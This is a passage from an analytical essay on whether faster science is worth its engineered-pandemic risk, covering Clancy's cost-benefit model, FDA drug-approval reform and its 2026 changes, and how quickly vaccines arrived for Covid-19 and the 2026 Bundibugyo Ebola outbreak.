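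*Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards* (2025) collected forecasts from 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 generalist forecasters. The median expert put the yearly risk of a human-caused epidemic with 100,000 deaths at 0.3%, and at 1.5% if AI models gained several abilities, including matching a top team of virologists at solving laboratory problems in a written test. Leading models now outperform expert virologists on tests of this kind.

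These figures can't be used directly in Clancy's model, because 100,000 deaths is far fewer than 1% of humanity, or about 80 million people. Applying the same fivefold increase to the tournament experts' estimate of the added yearly risk of death would raise that estimate to 0.19%, above the break-even point. But those experts may already have allowed for better AI. And if the increase comes from AI companies' work, pausing academic science would do little to prevent it.

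A randomised trial by a group called Active Site points the other way. It tested whether access to AI models makes people better at practical laboratory work, and forecasters tried to predict the results. Superforecasters were more accurate than experts in biosecurity or virology, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*. After seeing the results, most forecasters slightly lowered their estimates of the chance of a large human-caused outbreak in 2028. Their estimates also moved closer together, which had not happened in 2022. None of these later studies included new forecasts of extinction, on which the long-run answer mainly depends.

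### When extinction costs more than the deaths

On the experts' figures, the chance of extinction accounts for more than half of the added yearly risk of death. The results so far give deaths from extinction the same weight as other deaths and exclude the loss of all later generations.

Clancy adds that loss in a separate branch of the model. His reason for discounting does not apply to extinction, because extinction's effect on the far future is easy to predict.

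In this branch, an extra year of science has an additional cost, which is roughly one year's extinction risk multiplied by the value of the future. Clancy measures that value in years of present world welfare, as the previous section did. On his figures, the ordinary net benefits of a year of science are worth about 0.03 such years with the superforecasters' forecasts, or 11 days. With the experts' forecasts they are worth about 0.021 years, or eight days. Dividing the benefit by the yearly extinction risk shows how valuable the future must be for a pause to be worthwhile:

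- Superforecasters: 0.03 ÷ 0.0000016 ≈ 19,000 years of present world welfare.
- Biosecurity experts: 0.021 ÷ 0.00023 ≈ 95 years.

Clancy rounds these to 20,000 and 100. Strictly, they refer to the part of the future after past trends have stopped being a guide.

The benefit is tiny compared with the 9 years of present world welfare that Ord's formula gave for bringing all progress forward by a year. One reason is that a pause in science delays only part of progress. Clancy also discounts the benefits heavily and leaves out the distant future, when an earlier start might have left people much better off.

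### Why an economist and a longtermist can disagree

An economist and a longtermist can accept the same forecasts and still disagree about whether the extra year is good, because they value the future differently. The table shows how the answer changes with the discount rate. Its first three rows use Clancy's formula for a future with a constant population and incomes that grow by 1% a year. The last row uses the million-year future from the previous section, in which life becomes ten times as good as it is now.

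| Yearly discount on later welfare | Value of the future, in years of present world welfare | Better choice on the experts' forecasts | Better choice on the superforecasters' forecasts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | about 60 | Continue science | Continue science |
| 1.1% | about 130 | Pause | Continue science |
| 0.2% | about 1,750 | Pause | Continue science |
| None | 10 million | Pause | Pause |

The 1.1% rate comes from the US government's 2023 guidance on weighing costs and benefits in the very long run. Tom Davidson, another researcher at Open Philanthropy, used 0.2% to value research because he saw little ethical reason to give future people less weight. So even a fairly conventional economist who accepts the experts' forecasts might favour a pause, but only someone who values the future very highly would favour one based on the superforecasters' forecasts.

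Longtermists usually value it that highly. In the million-year example, the superforecasters' estimate of a 0.00016% extinction risk implies an expected loss of 16 years of present world welfare, against a benefit of 11 days. That loss would exceed even the 9 years gained by bringing all progress forward.

A moderately long future can be enough to justify a pause if people become richer. Tyler Cowen, the economist who argues for faster growth, has said he expects humanity to last for centuries but not for 50,000 years. Clancy points out that if people were on average ten times as rich as today, each year would be worth about 2.2 years of present world welfare. About 10,000 years of such a future would then justify a pause, even on the superforecasters' figures.

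In the 80,000 Hours interview, Clancy contrasted this with AI. Many people think AI could cause a catastrophe within their own or their children's lifetimes, so they can support AI risk work without giving special weight to the far future. Giving the far future that weight can reverse the conclusion about science.

### Could faster science reduce the danger?

Clancy considers two ways faster science might lower extinction risk. One is by making the time of perils less dangerous, for example by helping researchers develop countermeasures more quickly. He expected this to matter a great deal and was surprised by how little it changed his results.

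A year of science lowers the yearly risk of dying from ordinary causes by about 0.26%. He uses this as a benchmark and assumes that a year of better science would cut the risks from engineered viruses by the same proportion. Under that assumption, the minimum value of the future that would justify a pause rises only from 95 to 111 years of present world welfare on the experts' forecasts, and from about 19,000 to about 22,000 years on the superforecasters'.

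The effect is small because the extra year of science also adds a year of danger. If the time of perils lasts about 50 years, cutting each year's risk by 0.26% removes only about 13% of one year's risk in total. Fully offsetting the added year would require a cut of about 2%.

Science might do better than this benchmark in an emergency. After May 2020, about one in 20 new scientific papers dealt with Covid-19, a subject that had hardly existed a year earlier. But more research does not guarantee a quick solution. Effective treatment for AIDS took many years to develop, and the mRNA vaccines against Covid-19 drew on decades of earlier research.

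Alternatively, science might end the time of perils. Researchers might develop a drug that works against almost any infection, or ultraviolet lamps that safely disinfect the air in buildings. The economist Leopold Aschenbrenner has argued that faster growth could get humanity through a dangerous period sooner. Suppose the danger begins in 10 years and science ends it in 30. If science moved twice as fast, the danger would begin in 5 years and end in 15, so it would last 10 years instead of 20.

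This could reverse the longtermist's conclusion, and Clancy gives it about even odds. But a single extra year of science is different from doubling its speed. If the extra year makes the dangerous period both start and end a year earlier, the period lasts just as long, so the extra year neither adds to extinction risk nor reduces it. It shortens the period only if it comes after the danger has begun, or if it speeds up the defences more than the weapons.

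Faster science lengthens the period of danger if something other than science ends it. In Clancy's main model, science determines when the danger begins, but only a great change such as transformative AI ends it, so each year of faster science adds a year of danger. The same would be true if safety depended mostly on monitoring and stockpiles of protective equipment, which take time to build. Biosecurity experts forecast that the yearly risk of an engineered pandemic would fall after 2050, but the tournament results do not show whether they expected science or better preparation to reduce it.

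It may also be too late for a pause to help. The published literature may already contain the discoveries needed to make dangerous viruses, and AI may eventually help people use them. Pausing science would then give up its benefits without delaying the danger, so continuing would be better however high the risk. Clancy gives about even odds that it is too late as well.

He estimates a 25% chance that the experts are right, a 50% chance that it is not too late, and a 50% chance that science cannot end the danger sooner. Multiplying these gives about a 6% chance that faster science does more harm than good. He concludes that faster science is very probably good, although he accepts that the losses in the remaining cases could outweigh the gains. He declines to calculate an overall expected value because he distrusts models that go so far beyond historical experience.

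Even a 6% chance that the experts' extinction estimate is right matters to a longtermist, because it implies a risk of about one in 70,000. In the million-year example, that is an expected loss of roughly 140 years of present world welfare. But the calculation must also include the chance that science shortens the period of danger, and the benefits of that could be just as large. As with the medical programme in the previous section, the answer depends on the effect on extinction risk, because the ordinary benefits of the extra year are worth only days of present world welfare.

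### Improving science instead of paying for more of it

Even without the risk of engineered pandemics, a return of about $70 per dollar would not meet Open Philanthropy's standard for grants. Clancy expects much larger returns from improving how scientific institutions work. Funders could run trials of different ways to choose projects, or pay researchers to check whether important results hold up. Governments could make it easier for talented scientists to move to places with good laboratories.

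In the 80,000 Hours interview, he illustrated the possible gain with invented figures. If spending $1 billion a year made all science 10% more effective, that would equal another $36 billion of research a year, since the world spends about $360 billion a year on science. At $70 of benefit per dollar, the extra research would be worth about $2.5 trillion a year, or about 2,500 times the $1 billion spent.

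A reform could do better than direct research funding with an improvement smaller than 10%. Spending $1 billion directly on research would add about 0.28% to the world's total research spending, so a reform costing the same would do better if it made science more than 0.28% more effective. Clancy's figures do not show how likely reforms are to achieve this.

In April 2026, Clancy estimated in *What's New Under the Sun* that raising American growth from 2% to 2.1% for a single year would be worth about $1.2 trillion. In his rough version of the calculation, each American gains 1.8 days of life and $90 a year for 25 years. The calculation does not include any danger from faster progress.

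A reform that makes all science more productive increases the harm from engineered pandemics as well as the benefits. If it speeds up discovery by 10% for ten years, cures and the time of perils both arrive about a year sooner. The high return on reform therefore answers the longtermist's objection only if the reform favours safer research or speeds up defences more than weapons.

Clancy doubts that funders can separate good discoveries from dangerous ones for long. The demand for better video games, for example, led to the chips that now run AI models. He therefore recommends speeding up science in general, with exceptions for unusually dangerous research, and separately funding work to reduce the risks. His programme adopted this approach and began consulting the foundation's biosecurity team about its plans. His colleagues still disagreed about whether faster science was good by itself,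 but he said most thought it was good when combined with work to reduce the risks.

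## Faster drug approval in the United States

Drug-approval reform is a way to get more out of medical research without paying for more of it. In the United States, the dispute centres on the efficacy requirement, which Congress added in 1962. Companies previously had to show the FDA only that a new medicine was safe, but since then they have also had to show that it works. The requirement calls for "substantial evidence" from adequate and well-controlled trials, which compare the drug with a placebo or another treatment in a way that separates its effects from chance. For decades the FDA usually expected two such trials.

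Most of the delay comes from the trials. Lowell Schiller, a former FDA policy chief, told a Senate committee in *Testimony of Lowell Schiller, JD* (2025) that a new drug takes nine years on average to get from the start of Phase 1 to an application for approval. The FDA then takes a median of 12 months to approve a standard drug and 8 months for a priority one, according to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *U.S. Chamber Comments on FDA's PDUFA VIII Reauthorization Process* (2026). In 1992, when Congress first let the agency charge companies fees to pay for reviewers, approval took more than 29 months on average. Reformers who hope to save several years must therefore change what evidence the FDA asks for, or how companies gather it.

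### Two ways to be wrong

A drug regulator can make two kinds of mistake: approving a useless or harmful drug (a Type I error), or rejecting or delaying a good one (a Type II error). Critics think the FDA worries too much about Type I errors. When an approved drug kills people, reporters can find the families and Congress can hold hearings, but patients who die waiting for a good drug die of the disease they already had, and nobody can tell which of them the drug would have saved. *A Deadly Caution* (2015), an article from the free-market foundation FEE, places these patients in an "invisible graveyard".

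The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, calls it "drug lag" when patients have to wait for a drug that eventually comes, and "drug loss" when no company ever develops a drug they need because the trials would cost too much.

The user fees introduced in 1992 sped up FDA drug reviews, which offers a test of whether the agency had been too slow. In *Assessing the Safety and Efficacy of the FDA*, Philipson and Berndt estimated that the faster reviews saved the equivalent of 180,000 to 310,000 years of life, while at most 56,000 were lost to drugs later withdrawn for safety reasons. Even the lowest estimate of the gain is more than three times the highest estimate of the loss. But the fees didn't remove the efficacy requirement, so we can infer little from this result about what would happen if the FDA accepted weaker evidence. The estimate of harm also leaves out approved drugs that are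 safe but ineffective.

### How strict a trial should be

The usual statistical test gives an ineffective drug a 2.5% chance of passing a trial by luck, whether the disease is mild or fatal. Isakov, Lo and Montazerhodjat (2019), in *Is the FDA too conservative or too aggressive?*, calculated what chance would do the least harm for each of 25 of the deadliest diseases. Their method, Bayesian decision analysis, starts with a probability that the drug works, assigns a level of harm to each kind of mistake, and finds the trial with the lowest expected harm.

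An earlier version of the paper, *Is the FDA Too Conservative or Too Aggressive?* (Montazerhodjat and Lo, 2015), measures harm to patients on a scale from 0 for no loss of health to 1 for death. Approving an ineffective drug does an estimated 0.07 of harm per patient through side effects. Rejecting a good drug does as much harm as the disease itself does under existing treatments, which is 0.71 per patient for pancreatic cancer and 0.05 for prostate cancer. The model also counts harm during the trial, because each extra participant delays a good drug for everyone else. With 1,000 patients in each group, the delay removes 4% of the drug's benefit.

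The trial produces a score. For an ineffective drug the score averages zero and usually falls between −2 and 2. For a drug that works it averages some higher number, *s*, which grows with the number of patients. The FDA approves the drug if its score is above a threshold. For a trial of a given size, expected harm is lowest when

Threshold = *s*/2 − ln(*R*)/*s*

where *R* is the cost of rejecting a good drug divided by the cost of approving a bad one, and the drug has even odds of working. If the two mistakes are equally costly, *R* is 1, its logarithm is zero, and the threshold lies halfway between the two averages. A more severe disease lowers it. For pancreatic cancer, *R* is about 10 and *s* about 2.8, so the threshold is about 0.6, and an ineffective drug has more than a one-in-four chance of passing. For prostate cancer, *R* is about 0.7 and *s* about 4.3. The threshold is then about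 2.25, which an ineffective drug passes only 1.2% of the time.

| Disease | Severity under existing treatments | Best chance of passing an ineffective drug | Patients in each group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pancreatic cancer | 0.71 | 27.9% | 1,027 |
| Cirrhosis of the liver | 0.49 | 16.6% | 1,300 |
| Lung cancer | 0.45 | 14.6% | 1,373 |
| Alzheimer's disease | 0.18 | 5.1% | 1,845 |
| Diabetes | 0.05 | 1.3% | 2,387 |
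| Prostate cancer | 0.05 | 1.2% | 2,414 |
| Conventional trial with a 90% chance of detecting a good drug | any | 2.5% | 1,345 |

The conventional test is too strict for 20 of the 25 diseases and too lenient for the other five, which include diabetes and breast cancer. The 2019 version gives similar results, with ranges of 23.9% to 27.8% for pancreatic cancer and 1.2% to 1.5% for prostate cancer.

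This supports a lower approval bar for most deadly diseases, but not smaller trials. For 22 of the 25 diseases, the best trial is larger than the conventional one in the table, because a larger trial misses fewer effective drugs. The best trials miss about 2% of them, while a conventional trial may miss 10% or 20%.

The old expectation of two trials is much stricter than any standard that is optimal in the model. An ineffective drug with a 2.5% chance of passing one trial has about a one-in-1,600 chance of passing two. The lowest optimal chance in the model is about one in 90, for chronic kidney disease. A second trial can also expose a mistake or an unusual group of patients in the first, a benefit the model does not include.

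The results also depend heavily on the assumption that a drug is as likely to work as not. If only one in ten of the drugs that reached this stage worked, the formula would lower the optimal chance of approving an ineffective drug for pancreatic cancer from 28% to about 8%, for a trial of the same size. The model also assumes that every ineffective drug does the same harm, and it leaves out the money that patients and insurers would waste on it.

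### What the FDA changed in 2026

In February 2026 Marty Makary, then the FDA's commissioner, and Vinay Prasad, who ran its centre for vaccines and other biological products, announced that the agency would no longer normally expect two pivotal trials. McCool reports in *FDA sets one pivotal trial as new default standard for regulatory approvals* that one trial with confirmatory evidence would generally be enough. This evidence might be results from a closely related disease, or laboratory findings on how the drug works. The law already allowed this combination, but the new default covers common diseases as well as rare ones, according to the law firm Arnold & Porter's *FDA Advances a Plausible Mechanism Framework for Rare Disease Drug Development* (2026).

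The FDA set out the policy in a revised draft guidance in June. A company that relies on one trial will generally need either a "highly persuasive" trial or "strong" confirmatory evidence (Latham & Watkins, *FDA Revises Draft Guidance on Demonstrating Substantial Evidence of Effectiveness*, 2026). The FDA will also consider how serious and common the disease is, and whether a second trial would be ethical and feasible. It may still ask for more trials (Arnold & Porter, *FDA Issues Revised Draft Guidance on Demonstrating Substantial Evidence of Effectiveness*, 2026). The agency took comments on the draft until 22 September (Goodwin, *FDA Revises Draft Guidance on Substantial Evidence of Effectiveness*, 2026).

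The change may save more money than time. A Phase 3 trial costs $282 million on average, according to Hogberg's *The Trump Administration's Best Healthcare Idea Isn't the One Getting Attention* (2026). But companies often run their two pivotal trials at the same time, in which case dropping one does not bring the drug to patients much sooner.

The guidance is part of Operation TrialBlazer, a wider US health department programme that also aims to start trials in people earlier. The FDA (2026) has published a clearer account of the manufacturing data a company needs before a first trial, and expects companies that submit only those data to save 6 to 12 months. In a pilot scheme, drug companies will work with academic medical centres or contract research firms on their applications for first trials, and will submit each application in parts as they finish them. The agency formally launched the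 pilot on 15 September (Wu, *FDA launches pilot program to speed up early US drug research*, 2026) and planned to receive the first applications in 2027 (BioCentury, *FDA moving fast on expedited IND pilot*, 2026).

Nobody has yet shown that these measures save time, and Pharmaceutical Executive (2026) describes the 6 to 12 months as a policy objective. Even after the FDA allows a trial, researchers must get approval from an ethics board, sign contracts with hospitals and recruit patients, as FDA's *America Must Address Early Clinical Development* acknowledges. Companies can already run their first trials in countries with lighter rules, such as Australia and China, and use the results in the United States. For those companies, the reform may do more to bring trials to the United States than to make drugs available sooner.

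The third change concerns rare diseases. Schiller says about 30 million Americans have a rare disease, but only about 5% of these diseases have an approved treatment. There are often too few patients for large randomised trials. In February the FDA issued draft guidance for therapies tailored to very small groups or even one person. On 14 October it announced a broader plan to "reimagine" how it regulates rare-disease treatments, with more flexible reviews. An analyst quoted in *FDA 'reset' continues with new plan for reviewing rare disease drugs* (Jensen, 2026) thought the plan could leave investors with less of a "guessing game".

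Predictability matters because companies decide whether to fund a trial years before they apply for approval. Fortune (2026) published a warning that companies may hold back if they expect the FDA to change a trial's agreed design late in the process. By July, Makary had left, and under acting commissioner Kyle Diamantas the agency had begun to revisit several disputed decisions.

### The $10 trillion estimate

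The largest claim for faster approval comes from Tomas Philipson, the economist who had studied the user fees and later served as acting chairman of the White House Council of Economic Advisers. In *The FDA's New Leaders Can Unleash Innovation*, Philipson (2026) wrote that developing drugs, biological products and medical devices one to six years faster would be worth $10 trillion to $49 trillion. Unleash Prosperity Now, a free-market advocacy group that campaigns for these reforms, published the estimate in a report called *The Multi-Trillion Dollar Opportunity in Reforming the FDA*.

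Philipson explains the method with a toothbrush. If you would pay $100 to brush your teeth for a year and a toothbrush costs $5, the toothbrush is worth 20 times its price. He puts the multiple for medical products at around 15. Americans spent about $676 billion on these products in 2024, and 15 times that is $10.1 trillion, which matches his figure for a gain of one year.

Most of the estimated $10 trillion is value to patients, so the American economy would not grow by that much. The gain would also arrive gradually, because a reform today can only bring forward future medicines, each of which people could use for an extra year.

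By Ord's formula for an advancement, bringing medicine forward by a year is worth $10 trillion if future products eventually add as much value as today's products provide. That could well happen, but it would take decades, and economists normally discount gains that far away.

The estimate may be too low because it uses American sales, which leave out patients in other countries. But multiplying sales by 15 makes no deduction for drugs that turn out not to work, which could make the estimate too high. Philipson's earlier study of user fees did estimate harm as well as benefits.

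Philipson uses "FDA approval process" to mean the whole decade of development, most of which companies spend on trials. Hogberg describes the same report as an estimate of cutting "FDA review timelines" by one to six years. If that phrase means the review itself, such cuts are impossible, because the review takes about a year. Hogberg also gives a different range, $4 trillion to $61 trillion for patients and producers together. The top of that range is about six times $10.1 trillion, which is what simple multiplication gives for six years.

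Faster development could create value by giving patients earlier access to drugs that companies would have developed anyway, and by encouraging companies to develop more drugs. Fox Business' *The overlooked reason why new drugs take so long* mentions both effects in its account of the report, but neither it nor Philipson's article divides the total between them. To separate them, one would first value the earlier arrival of a fixed list of future drugs, then estimate how many more drugs companies would develop if trials were cheaper and sales began sooner.

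Multiplying sales by 15 gives $10 trillion for the first step alone. The second could be large too. An article from the Manhattan Institute, another free-market think-tank, describes a scenario in which Phase 3 trials are abolished. Suppose a drug earns 10% more than it costs to develop. If development became 25% cheaper, the same revenue would be 47% more than the cost. Revenue would also start about three years earlier, which would raise the margin to about 60%. Returns like these would attract investment, but the arithmetic assumes that doctors would buy as much of a drug without the evidence from Phase 3.

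### Approvals that rest on fewer studies

The FDA had been accepting less evidence for years before it changed its policy. Kaplan (2026), in *Changes in evidence used for FDA Novel Drug Approvals*, examined every new drug the agency approved from 2016 to 2024 and the 6,763 studies linked to them. The number of studies supporting each approval fell steadily, and from 2017 onwards the most common number was one. Industry paid for a growing share of the studies, while the National Institutes of Health, the main public funder of American medical research, supported fewer.

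Kaplan concludes that approving drugs with fewer supporting studies may bring treatments to patients sooner but raises concerns about the strength of the evidence. A count of studies can't show whether the newer drugs work less well. One large trial may be more informative than two small ones, and the count could also fall because companies are developing more drugs for rare diseases. The trend suggests that the 2026 policy will change less than either its supporters or its critics expect, because many drugs already reached the market with a single supporting study.

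FDA approval usually leads insurers and public programmes to pay for a drug, so mistakenly approving one on weak evidence can divert billions of dollars from care that works. Patients also lose time if they take a useless drug instead of a better one.

In the long run, the effect on later research may matter more. If each drug has a 50% chance of working, about 22% of those approved under the model's best threshold for pancreatic cancer would be ineffective. Researchers normally test a new drug against the existing treatment, so some would be comparing theirs with a drug that does nothing. If a trial then showed only that the new drug was no worse, regulators could approve a second ineffective drug. Other scientists might spend years on similar compounds because they believed the first drug had shown that the approach works. Patients may also be unwilling to join a trial with a placebo group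 once they can get an approved drug.

Under its accelerated approval programme, the FDA approves drugs for serious diseases on the basis of an early sign, such as a shrinking tumour, that is "reasonably likely to predict" a real benefit. The company must then run further trials to confirm it. Schiller reports that the FDA has approved over 300 drugs this way since 1992, and that by December 2021 it had confirmed the benefit of half. Patients got those drugs a median of 3.2 years earlier than if they had waited for confirmation. Patients had also been taking the other half, for which the evidence was still incomplete or the benefit had not held up.

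Kaplan also found that companies and other sponsors took longer on average than the legal limit of one year to post their results. Enforcing that limit would help other researchers learn sooner and would not require the FDA to lower its standards.

### Reforming the efficacy requirement or ending it

In a published letter, Philipson (2025) urged Congress to relax or repeal the 1962 requirement. He pointed out that the government already trusts doctors to judge whether many drugs work. Once the FDA has approved a drug for one disease, doctors may prescribe it "off-label" for others without waiting for the agency to assess those uses.

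Repealers also cite the economist Sam Peltzman's study of the 1962 law. According to the blog Healthcare Economist, he concluded that the law cost consumers, on balance, about as much as a 5–10% tax on all prescriptions. That is a serious cost, though far smaller than one might infer from Philipson's figures. At 5–10% of today's $676 billion in sales, the cost would be $34 billion to $68 billion a year, and would take about 150 to 300 years to reach $10 trillion. The comparison is rough, because Peltzman studied the drugs of the 1960s, and today's trials are longer and more expensive.

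One weakness of the off-label argument is that a drug used off-label has already passed efficacy trials for one disease, so doctors know a good deal about its dose and side effects. If Congress repealed the efficacy requirement, many drugs would reach doctors with no such record. Doctors couldn't easily learn from experience whether these drugs work, since many patients recover without treatment and others get worse despite a good drug.

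Safety is also hard to judge without knowing efficacy. Side effects acceptable in a drug for pancreatic cancer would be unacceptable in one for hay fever. A company that can already sell its drug also has less reason to pay for a trial that might show it to be useless. Insurers could refuse to pay without a trial, or the government could fund the trials itself. Either would preserve some of the information about efficacy, but someone would still have to spend the time and money that repeal was meant to save.

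Rangan (2026), in *Changing What We Ask Of The FDA*, proposes a compromise in which companies could sell a drug privately once it had passed a basic safety review, but Medicare and Medicaid, the public insurance programmes, would pay for it only after a full review of its efficacy and cost. Companies would still have a strong reason to run trials, because these programmes cover so many patients. People who could afford to pay for themselves would get new drugs first and take more of the risk.

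Incremental reformers want to keep the efficacy requirement but make it cheaper to meet. Schiller recommends wider use of external controls, in which researchers compare treated patients with records of similar patients outside the trial, so that fewer people need to take a placebo. He also wants the FDA to accept more data from ordinary medical care and to use AI to check large datasets. According to a paper from the Senate HELP Committee, which oversees health policy, different FDA teams ask for very different amounts of testing, which makes the process an unpredictable "black box" for small companies. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce says problems at factories are a leading reason for delays even when trial results are good. Earlier meetings about those problems could save time without weakening the evidence.

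ITIF's *Streamlining Drug Approvals Without Compromising Safety* (2025) describes a study of one incremental reform, the FDA's "breakthrough therapy" scheme, which gives promising drugs for serious diseases more help from the agency during development. The scheme shortened the time to market without lowering safety standards.

In practice the two camps overlap. Unleash Prosperity's *Trump Can Win the Race To Cure Deadly Diseases* (2026) lists six steps that Philipson now recommends, including better guidance on external controls, more use of AI, and rewards for companies that keep collecting evidence after a drug goes on sale. None of the six would repeal the 1962 requirement, so a donor can support much of this programme without deciding whether the requirement should exist.

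### What would last, and what a campaign could claim

Even on Philipson's figures, the immediate benefits of faster approval look small compared with the value of the whole future. In Clancy's model, about $24 trillion of benefits from science are worth 11 days of present world welfare. At the same rate, $10 trillion is worth between four and five days, and $49 trillion about three weeks. In the million-year example, cutting existential risk by about one in 800 million would be worth as much as the $10 trillion.

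The benefits could be larger if earlier drugs also bring later discoveries forward. If a reform permanently shortened drug development by one year, every later drug would arrive a year sooner, but medicine would never be more than one year ahead of where it would otherwise have been. Even a permanent reform is therefore a one-off advancement. If all of medicine kept that one-year lead, it would be worth 3 years of present world welfare on the assumptions used earlier, provided that progress does not bring the end of humanity nearer.

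The time saved by faster approval raises the rate of discovery only if it accumulates, which happens when researchers need the results of one trial before they can design the next drug. If the reform cut each generation of drugs from 12 years to 11, medicine would gain a year with every generation and progress about 9% faster. Cheaper trials would also raise the rate if companies spent the savings on testing more ideas. But much research can build on laboratory work and early trials without waiting for approval, so the real increase would be well below 9%. The reform could even slow discovery if it made trial results less reliable.

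A reform campaign's impact is only the change that would not have happened without it. Philipson's study may have helped bring about the FDA's reform, but it does not account for all of it. Unleash Prosperity's *Hooray FDA to Speed Up New Drugs* (2026) credits his research with helping to launch the new FDA policy, which the agency announced three weeks after the study came out. But Makary and Prasad had already announced the one-trial default in February. BioCentury attributes the effort to speed up early trials largely to competition from China and Australia, and reports that both parties support it. *The Build More Agenda*, from the bipartisan Build America Caucus in the House of Representatives, also pledges to start promising trials up to a year sooner.

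New donors would probably achieve more by funding changes that have fewer supporters or that a later commissioner could not easily undo. The next opportunity is the law that allows the FDA to charge user fees, which Congress must renew before it expires on 30 September 2027. Reforms that Congress writes into that law should last longer than guidance, which the agency can revise itself.

Suppose a campaign has a one-in-ten chance of bringing such a reform forward by a year, and the reform makes medicine progress 9% faster. Success would put medicine about a month ahead of where it would otherwise be, which is worth roughly 100 days of present world welfare if the lead lasts. The campaign's expected value is then about 10 days of welfare, the same as that of cutting existential risk by one in 370 million. If the reform speeds up medicine by only 1%, the equivalent cut is about one in three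 billion.

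## Vaccines and defences against pandemics

Some medical work also reduces existential risk. Fast vaccines, broad antiviral drugs and cleaner indoor air would save lives in an ordinary flu season and could also stop an engineered virus from destroying civilisation. A donor can fund these defences without speeding up the rest of science, and so avoid much of the danger Clancy found in an extra year of scientific progress.

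### Bringing the defences forward

Nick Bostrom called this approach differential technological development. In a definition quoted in *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* (2022), he wrote that we should slow down dangerous technologies, especially those that raise existential risk, and speed up beneficial ones, especially those that protect us from nature or from other technologies.

Suppose a set of defences would end the danger from engineered viruses. Bringing only those defences forward by a year would spare humanity a year of risk, whereas bringing all of science forward by a year would leave the dangerous period just as long. In the million-year example, having the defences a year earlier is worth 16 years of present world welfare on the superforecasters' estimate of extinction risk and 2,300 years on the biosecurity experts' estimate. Bringing all progress forward by a year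 is worth 9 years. If the defences removed only a tenth of the risk, having them a year earlier would be worth 1.6 years on the superforecasters' estimate or 230 on the experts'.

For this to work, people must be able to predict which technologies will reduce risk and change which come first. In *Differential technology development*, Sandbrink, Hobbs and colleagues find that both are sometimes possible, and suggest that research funders and regulators consider the idea. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) is pessimistic about relying on defences to make widely available AI safe, because those defences would have to work against every weapon of mass destruction. Pandemic defences can be worth funding without meeting that standard, since lowering one risk is valuable even if others remain.

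### How Covid-19 vaccines arrived in eleven months

Developing a vaccine can take ten years or longer, according to *Operation Warp Speed* (2020), a report by the GAO, the US Congress's audit office. Moderna's Covid-19 vaccine took less than a year. The table divides that time into stages, starting on the day scientists published the virus's genome.

| Stage | Dates | Days |
|---|---|---|
| Designing the vaccine | 11 to 13 January 2020 | 2 |
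| Making the first doses and testing them in the laboratory | 13 January to 16 March | 63 |
| Early trials in people | 16 March to 27 July | 133 |
| Phase 3 trial, up to the application | 27 July to 30 November | 126 |
| FDA review | 30 November to 18 December | 18 |

Design and review together took less than three weeks, and nearly all the remaining time went to testing. But the FDA's standards also affected how long testing took. For an emergency authorisation, the agency wanted Phase 3 results clearly showing that a vaccine was safe and effective, and the trials followed participants for about two months to look for side effects.

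The US government announced Operation Warp Speed on 15 May 2020 and had committed about $13 billion to it by the end of the year. GAO's *Operation Warp Speed* (2021) describes how the programme supported six vaccines based on several technologies, in case some failed. Companies overlapped trial phases and ran some animal studies alongside human trials. They also began large-scale manufacturing before they knew whether their vaccines worked, in some cases at the government's financial risk. They still ran large efficacy trials, so most of the time saved came from spending money earlier rather than from accepting weaker evidence.

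After authorisation, manufacturing became the bottleneck. Companies had released 63.7 million doses by the end of January 2021, enough for about 32 million people, but the programme's goal was 300 million. Staff at one factory waited 4 to 12 weeks for supplies that had usually arrived within a week before the pandemic. Governments also caused delays. *Estimating the impact of implementation and timing of the COVID-19 vaccination programme* calculates that Brazil could have saved another 47,000 people over 60 by starting its campaign earlier.

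### What earlier vaccination would have saved

The first person outside a trial received a COVID-19 vaccine on 8 December 2020. Watson, Barnsley and colleagues (2022) estimate in *Global impact of the first year of COVID-19 vaccination* that vaccination prevented about 14.4 million deaths over the following year.

Barnsley, Olivera Mesa and colleagues (2024), in *Impact of the 100 days mission for vaccines on COVID-19*, modelled what would have happened if vaccination had begun on 20 April 2020, 100 days after scientists published the genome and 232 days earlier than it actually did. They fitted their model to excess deaths in 180 countries and territories, excluding China, and moved each country's vaccination campaign forward. The earlier start would have prevented another 8.3 million deaths by the end of 2021, more than half of them in lower-middle-income countries. Removing supply shortages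 and strengthening health systems as well would have raised the figure to 11 million. If governments had instead used the earlier vaccines to lift restrictions sooner, the figure would have been 5.8 million.

The Coalition for Epidemic Preparedness Innovations (CEPI), which leads the campaign for 100-day vaccines, partly funded the study. The main scenario also assumes that manufacturers could have supplied as many doses in April as they did in December. Faster approval alone would not have made that supply possible, because the factories were not ready.

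### Infecting volunteers deliberately

In a human challenge trial of a vaccine, researchers deliberately expose participants to the disease instead of waiting for them to catch it, as they would in an ordinary Phase 3 trial. This means they need fewer people and get an answer sooner. In March 2020 the ethicist Nir Eyal and the epidemiologists Marc Lipsitch and Peter Smith proposed such trials for Covid-19 vaccines, using healthy young volunteers.

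Supporters argued that society already lets people take similar risks for others, for example by donating a kidney, and that each week saved would prevent many deaths. Critics pointed out that doctors had no reliable treatment to offer if a volunteer became seriously ill. A vaccine that protected 25-year-olds might fail in 80-year-olds, and a small trial would miss rare side effects.

A challenge trial also takes time to prepare, because researchers must produce a suitable batch of virus and find a safe dose. British researchers infected their first Covid-19 volunteers in March 2021, three months after mass vaccination had begun. With earlier preparation, a challenge trial could have replaced part of Moderna's 126-day Phase 3 trial. If the FDA had still insisted on two months of safety monitoring, this would have saved about two months at most. In Barnsley and colleagues' main estimate, each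 day of delay led to an average of 36,000 deaths. At that rate, starting vaccination two months earlier could have saved about two million lives, or fewer if doses had run short.

Challenge trials would help least in the worst pandemics. Few ethics boards would let researchers infect volunteers with a virus that kills many young adults and has no treatment.

### The 100-day target in the 2026 Ebola outbreak

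An Ebola outbreak declared in the Democratic Republic of the Congo on 15 May 2026 is testing how close the world is to the 100-day target. The cause is Bundibugyo virus, which had no licensed vaccine. Gavi's *From market failure to epidemic preparedness* (2026) attributes this gap to market failure.

Oxford University adapted the technology behind its Covid-19 vaccine to make one against Bundibugyo ebolavirus, and took it from concept to clinic in eight weeks. Xinhua's *First volunteer vaccinated in world's first Bundibugyo ebolavirus vaccine trial* (2026) reports that the first volunteer was vaccinated on 24 July, 70 days after the declaration. But the vaccine entered an efficacy trial only on 30 November, 199 days after the declaration, according to CEPI's *First vaccine designed for Bundibugyo ebolavirus begins efficacy testing in DRC* (2026). That trial had opened in October with an existing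 vaccine against a related virus.

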